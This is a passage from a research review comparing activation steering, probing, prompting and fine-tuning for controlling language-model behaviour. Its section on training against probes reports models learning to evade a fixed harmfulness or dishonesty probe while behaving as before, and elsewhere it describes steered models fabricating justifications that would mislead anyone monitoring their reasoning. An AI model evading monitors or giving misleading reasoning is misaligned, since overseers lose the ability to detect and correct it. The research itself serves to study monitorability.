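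This is good evidence that the direction helps control the behaviour. But the random control is fairly easy to beat, because a random direction in 8,192 dimensions contains very little of the hidden state. Removing another direction that the model uses would be a harder test.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a control of that kind when adding directions. They studied whether two reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function. A probe predicted the decision before any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. At the highest strength, adding or subtracting the mean difference flipped 11 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and sign. The control, a direction for true and false statements taken from a different dataset, flipped none.

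The steered models often invented reasons for the new decision. On one benchmark, two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the responses in which steering made Qwen3-4B switch to calling a tool, and 53 of those contained made-up facts or settings. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model set the volume to 100. Someone monitoring such a model through its written reasoning would be reading a justification for a choice that the steering had made.

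### Why a good predictor can be a bad handle

Both experiments steered with mean differences, even though other directions can separate the same examples better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. If $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference between two kinds of text and $\Sigma$ describes how much hidden states vary within each kind, the directions are

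$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

With a small $\lambda$, the direction avoids noisy parts of the hidden state. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the plain mean difference.

For example, a hidden state might have two numbers, with a mean difference of (2, 1) between groups and variances of 4 and 0.25 within each group. With $\lambda = 0$, the direction is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which relies almost entirely on the second number because it is less noisy. If the values are normally distributed, this direction has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference. But if later layers act mainly on the first number, pushing the hidden state along (0.5, 4) will have little effect on the model's behaviour.

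Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern for truthfulness. They compared directions at strengths that changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For positive and negative sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions in between did 27 to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for probing and steering. The best steering directions still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did.

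In other experiments too, directions that predicted behaviour well did not always steer it well. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 for steering, while the average of several trained probes scored 0.530. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B to perfectly distinguish questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, but steering along the mean difference between the two made the model fabricate more. By contrast, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its answer in code marks.

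A probe that predicts a behaviour can still be useful for steering it. In ASTEER, steering Gemma and Llama with probe weights succeeded slightly more often than steering them with mean differences, but in Qwen it succeeded much less often. These average success rates depend on the steering strengths tested.

Steering probably also depends on the kind of behaviour. A model can ask a question, call a tool or choose a format on almost any prompt, but being correct requires a different action for each question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tried seven ways of turning the correctness probe for logic puzzles into an intervention, including using mean differences, trained adapters and the probe's own weights. None consistently changed the success rate on new puzzles, although the tests were small.

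### Using the forecast as a gate

A predictor that works badly for steering can still be used to decide when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on factual questions, using the mean difference to push the models towards "I don't know". They called a wrong answer uncertain if it recurred in at most two of five further samples, and confident if it recurred in at least four. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the rate of "I don't know" responses.

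| Model | Uncertain wrong answers | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Random directions also affected uncertain answers more than confident ones, but the effect was much weaker. Steering barely changed the confident errors, which are the most likely to mislead a user.

They then used a probe on the last prompt token as a gate and steered only the questions it flagged. They adjusted the strength of ungated steering so that both methods lost the same number of correct answers. Gated steering converted more uncertain errors in every model (29 against 25 points in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma). Unlike the token-level gates described earlier, this one operates before the answer begins. It isn't clear that the gate needs the hidden state, though. A gate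 based on the model's uncertainty about its first answer token met the team's preset standard in Llama, while the probe met it only in Qwen.

### When the warning becomes a target

FPCG uses its probe's scores to choose text, which makes those scores misleading for the text it chooses. Suppose ten candidate sentences each have a true probability of 0.5 of leading to the unwanted behaviour, and the probe's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.27 on average, although the chosen sentence is no safer than the others. Kortukov and colleagues avoid this problem in their results by counting what the model finally did, but an operator who relied on the same probe for reassurance would be misled.

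Training against a probe is riskier because it changes the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on harmful compliance and dishonesty. The training penalises each token of the model's response by

$$\max(0,\ 1 + z(h))$$

where a positive probe score $z(h)$ means "harmful" or "dishonest". A token with a score of 0.5 costs 1.5, and a token at −1 or below costs nothing. The model can reduce this cost by behaving better, or by shifting its hidden states along the probe's direction while behaving as before.

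With a fixed probe, the models mostly learned to evade it. The penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead refitted the probe after every training step, so that it followed the changing hidden states, harmfulness fell substantially. In Qwen3-14B, a measure of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, without a loss of general ability.

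New linear probes could still detect both properties afterwards. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 in the original models. Training against a probe therefore need not hide a property from later probes. The result is weaker evidence about early warning, because the new probes classified finished, labelled texts rather than forecasting the trained model's own misbehaviour.

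The safety training also disrupted the text of a large share of responses, especially from Mistral 7B, while the honesty training left responses coherent. The safety-trained models rarely refused openly, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

A probe can also stop working when nobody trains against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar material to 0.376 across four models, which is worse than guessing. The paper suggests this may happen because the true answer and the expected answer are always the same in situations where the model is supposed to tell the truth. A probe trained only on those situations may learn to recognise the expected answer, and would then mislead exactly when the model is supposed to lie.

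## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and damage to other abilities

An operator who wants different behaviour from a model can ask for it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on examples. Few of the steering experiments described so far compared steering with either method. In early 2025, prompting beat every form of steering on the main benchmark by a wide margin. Steering methods that use more training have since caught up, but the best of them change the whole hidden state at every layer, and sparse features still trail. Steering can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change.

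### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same scale. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come from the published labels of sparse features in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection task is to recognise new texts that contain the concept. The steering task is to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept into the answer.

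GPT-4o-mini gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 on the three parts gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any part makes the overall score zero, so a fluent answer that is all about the bridge and ignores the question gets 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then tested that strength on five others.

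| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature with the best AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

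The benchmark counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, although the method learns a change to the hidden state and doesn't change the model's weights. ReFT-r1, the benchmark team's own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting had a clear lead in the 9-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 1.07. In the 2-billion-parameter model it averaged 0.71, and LoReFT did equally well.

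The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing a sparse feature by its AUROC raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Detection was fairly easy even without the model's internals, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

AxBench is an imperfect guide to correcting bad behaviour because it tests whether a method can add a subject to an answer, while a correction usually has to remove something. Wu and colleagues say that sparse features did poorly partly because of their labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

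### Better labels, better training

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) followed up the point about labels by matching the sparse features of the larger Gemma model to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active on posts tagged "baseball" and seldom on others. With these labels, steering with single features came close to LoRA's published AxBench score on several sites but stayed below prompting.

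These scores are not fully comparable. LoRA was tested on the original 500 concepts, and the new ones were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench tests every method on every concept. Someone who wants to stop a model from flattering its users needs a method that works on flattery, even if no feature matches it cleanly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

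Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took prompting as something to copy. They had a model answer with an instruction in the prompt, then processed the same answer without the instruction. If a token's hidden state is (3, 1) with the instruction and (1, 1) without it, the instruction's effect there is (2, 0). These effects turned out to be large at some tokens and close to zero at others, while an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their replacement learns a dose for each token:

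$$h \to h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

Training adjusts the direction $z$ and the dose formula at every layer until the hidden states resemble those that the instruction produced. On AxBench, the trained method scored 0.871 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 in the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Constant vectors trained in the same way scored 0.783 and 1.053, so much of the gain doesn't depend on varying the dose. In the smaller model, the steered answers contained more of the concept but were noticeably less relevant to the question.

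Steering may be most useful together with a prompt. On a test of formatting instructions, Mistral 7B complied 61.8% of the time with a prompt alone. When Heyman and Vandeputte added learned steering at one layer, compliance rose to 85.5%, but a coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. Gemma 2 9B's compliance rose from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.

Fine-tuning scores have also changed. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the smaller Gemma, where Wu and colleagues had measured 0.64. The newer experiment compared four learning rates and, for each concept, used the one that scored best on the other 499 concepts. Careful tuning probably accounts for much of the improvement, which moved LoRA from well below prompting to well above it. I would not read much into small differences on this benchmark.

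### Broad aims and exact wording

How well a method works also depends on the kind of target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests the same behavior at three levels of detail. For example, a model might have to sound enthusiastic at the broadest level, do so through celebratory emphasis at the next, and include the word "hooray" at the finest. The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 9B over language features, personality and sentiment. The scoring resembles AxBench's but runs from 0 to 4.

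| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matched a plain prompt at the broadest level but did much worse at the finest, where the mean difference had almost no effect. A constant push at every token is poorly suited to producing one particular word once, which fits Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that instructions act unevenly. In the Qwen and Llama models, a prompt with three worked examples beat steering even at the broadest level.

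Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why prompting leads on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. Steering's trouble with exact wording may matter less for correcting flattery and overconfidence, which are broad.

### Switching the output language

Language is a convenient test for comparing kinds of units because a program can check which language the output is in. In the EACL workshop paper *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, language neurons and single sparse features. To find the features, they ran 1,000 sentences in six languages through each model and looked for features much more active in one language than in the others. They selected the neurons using an earlier method for finding neurons tied to a language.

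Three models translated English sentences. The prompted models were told which language to use, while the steered ones were told only to translate into "a target language". The table averages results across German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. BLEU measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Right language: prompt | Neurons | Feature | BLEU: prompt | Neurons | Feature |
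|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 5% | 96% | 30.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 25% | 91% | 34.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 45% | 91% | 30.7 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

A single feature changed the language almost as reliably as a prompt did, and far more reliably than the neurons. Part of the feature's advantage over the neurons may come from how it was chosen. Zwirner and colleagues tried three features in every layer, 78 to 126 per language, and reported the best one's result, apparently on the same 100 translations they used to choose it. They don't describe a similar search for the neurons.

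The steered models' BLEU scores were low partly because the models often translated the sentence correctly and then kept writing, sometimes repeating digits until they reached the length limit. Scoring only the first sentence would show how much of the loss comes from bad translation and how much from the extra text.

In the second task, Llama received a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. Each cell shows the share of 100 answers in the right language, then the share of those that were correct.

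| Language | Feature | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38%, 71% | 36%, 75% | 84%, 71% |
| Spanish | 80%, 55% | 29%, 62% | 95%, 67% |
| Chinese | 82%, 58% | 20%, 65% | 96%, 57% |

Here the feature controlled the language better than the prompt in Spanish and Chinese, and combining the two worked best in all three languages. Prompting was at a disadvantage, however, because this Llama is a base model that was not tuned to follow instructions. Among answers in the right language, the steered ones were correct 4 to 7 points less often than the prompted ones, but with only 20 to 36 prompted answers to compare, this gap could easily be chance. Zwirner and colleagues did not test the language neurons on this task, so the neurons' effect on question answering is unknown.

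### CreativityNeuro

A weight edit can succeed at its aim and still make answers less useful. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, wanted models to give less predictable answers to open-ended questions. They ran each model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scored every weight by its size and the size of its inputs:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_t |W_{ij}|\,|x_{j,t}|$$

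The method picks weights that rank in the top few per cent on the creative prompts but not on the plain ones, and multiplies them by $1 + \alpha$. A weight has the same value in both rankings, so its rank can differ only because the inputs differ. With a cut-off at 10%, a weight that ranks at 9.9% on the creative prompts and 10.1% on the plain ones counts as creative, so some of the selection may be close to arbitrary.

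On a test that asks for ten unrelated words, the edited models averaged the 94th percentile of human scores. Activation steering did equally well, and prompting reached the 88th. The methods differed more on harder tasks, where 720 people rated the answers. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's $d$, the difference in average rating between edited and unedited answers, measured in standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.36 means an edited answer would outscore an unedited one about 60% of the time.

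| Task | Quality | Average effect over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | Originality | +0.36 |
| Unusual uses for an object | Surprise | +0.43 |
| Unusual uses for an object | Usefulness | Fell |
| Game-show challenges | Originality | +0.40 |
| Game-show challenges | Creativity | +0.24 |

One edited model generated the idea of hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba, which raters found original but not very useful. Activation steering did not reliably improve performance on these tasks.

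Schapiro and colleagues regard the loss of usefulness as expected, because more original answers already tended to be less useful before the edit (correlation −0.49). The edit might therefore have moved the models along an existing trade-off without improving it. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness was 15.2% higher after the edit, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.18$).

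The edit also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.13 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding every weight that ranked highly on MMLU questions. That roughly halved the number of edited weights, but accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. They conclude that the weights for creativity and factual knowledge can't be separated. The importance score may instead be a poor guide to what each weight does, as they acknowledge. Scaling the same number of random weights would help to tell these explanations apart, but they report no such test.

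### Why side effects arise

One cause is that most units have several roles. If the same weights help with surprising answers and with factual questions, any multiplier that strengthens the first also affects the second. The MMLU loss fits this explanation, as does the German edit that also damaged Italian.

Another cause is that steering can push activations to values the model does not normally produce, which later layers were not trained to handle. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its account of lost abilities on this assumption. On AxBench, larger steering strengths always made answers less relevant to the instruction, and when steering was applied in the earlier layers, very large strengths also made the concept appear less in the answers.

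Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering with prompting as ways to make Qwen2.5-7B express personality traits. Prompting produced a trait score of 71.6 out of 100. A mean-difference steering vector scored higher, at 74.8, when they let coherence fall to 80, but only 34.8 when the text had to be as coherent as a prompted model's.

Steering a model's activations in a straight line can take them outside their normal range, even when the endpoint is within it. Suppose a model represents the hours of a clock as points on a circle, with three o'clock at (1, 0) and nine o'clock at (−1, 0). The straight line between them passes through (0, 0), which represents no hour, while a path around the circle passes through six o'clock. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday.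 Steering along curved paths fitted to the model's activations changed its answers smoothly and in order, while steering along straight paths led to outputs far from its usual ones.

Keeping the hidden state's length constant isn't enough to prevent the damage. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared two methods that preserve this length, and at high strengths one raised perplexity much more than the other. A more cautious approach is to cap an activation, changing it only when it passes a limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues that capping should disturb the model less than adding a vector everywhere, and measures how far each method moves activations from their unsteered distribution.

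Other parts of the model can also compensate for a change, as they sometimes do after an ablation. A researcher who sees little effect may then strengthen the intervention and cause more damage elsewhere. Heyman and Vandeputte found a related effect when they added a vector rather than ablating part of the model. They measured how far steered hidden states were from those of a prompted model, on a scale where an unsteered model scores 1. Steering at one layer pushed the error above 1 at that layer, but it fell below 1 in later layers. They interpret this as the model partly undoing an unnatural change. Ablating part of the model and then measuring every later component would test compensation more directly.

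### Measuring many behaviours at once

A test of general knowledge can miss changes in behaviour. CircuitSteer's loss of refusals, for example, would not show up in an MMLU score. *SteeringSafety* (2025) therefore measures nine aspects of safety, including refusal, hallucination and bias, after steering any one of them. It reports that changing one routinely affects others, and calls this entanglement.

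*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers a set of behaviours one at a time and measures the effect of each on 67 others. The results form a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each affected one. Each entry is the slope of the affected behaviour's score against steering strength. If a politeness vector at strengths 0, 1 and 2 gave flattery scores of 2, 3 and 4, the entry for flattery in the politeness row would be 1. A negative entry means steering suppresses the other behaviour.

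To make these slopes more meaningful, the researchers first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour before the text degrades, because gibberish would change every score. They also drop directions that don't reliably change the behaviour they target. They measure side effects on a pool of prompts suited to many different behaviours, because a side effect can appear only on prompts that allow it, and mathematics problems, for example, would reveal little about flattery.

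### Localisation and editing since 2023

Finding exactly where a behaviour arises may not help researchers edit it with few side effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* gave evidence of this for stored facts in 2023, and Wang and Veitch later did so for truthfulness. AxBench shows a similar gap between detecting a concept and steering towards it.

Some newer results are positive. Jørgensen and Hansen originally selected features partly by their effect on the output, but dropping that measure made little difference, and features chosen only because they were active on the right posts still steered well. Zwirner and colleagues found that the later layers, where features were most specific to one language, were usually the best to steer. Reading may be a better guide to steering for topics and languages, which appear directly in the words the model writes, than for truthfulness, which depends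 on what the words mean.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues asked how many directions it takes to control refusal in two small models. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and adding more helped little. But several distinct directions worked about equally well, so success with one doesn't show that refusal is located there.

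By contrast, even five directions did not reliably control refusals that follow an instruction to decline everything. In Qwen2.5-3B, attempts with three or more directions made the text less coherent. Directions found for safety refusals also had little influence on these refusals. A safeguard or monitor built on one kind of refusal therefore needs separate testing on the other, even though the two may look alike.

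### Controls for a convincing claim

To show that steering is the better tool, researchers need to compare it with a good prompt and with fine-tuning, each tuned as carefully as the steering. LoRA's rise from 0.64 to 0.914 shows how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage. Researchers should also test steering and prompting together, since the combination has often beaten either alone. They should compare the methods at equal coherence or at an equal loss of other abilities, as Heyman and Vandeputte did in their personality tests.

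Researchers who make a claim about particular units should also run the random controls described earlier, preferably with units of similar size and activity. They should choose units and strengths on one set of questions and report results on another, especially when they pick the best of many candidates.

Many of the gains and losses at issue are only 1 to 3 percentage points, and detecting effects that small takes a large sample. If accuracy is near 50%, the difference in accuracy between two independent sets of 100 answers has a standard error of about 7 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes 5,000 answers per set, though fewer are usually needed if both versions of the model answer the same questions.

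Off-target tests should cover ordinary abilities, other behaviours, harmless requests that resemble the unwanted ones, and the fluency of the steered answers. Researchers should also check automatic judges, because Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the requested topic but received a concept score of zero, which makes the overall AxBench score zero.
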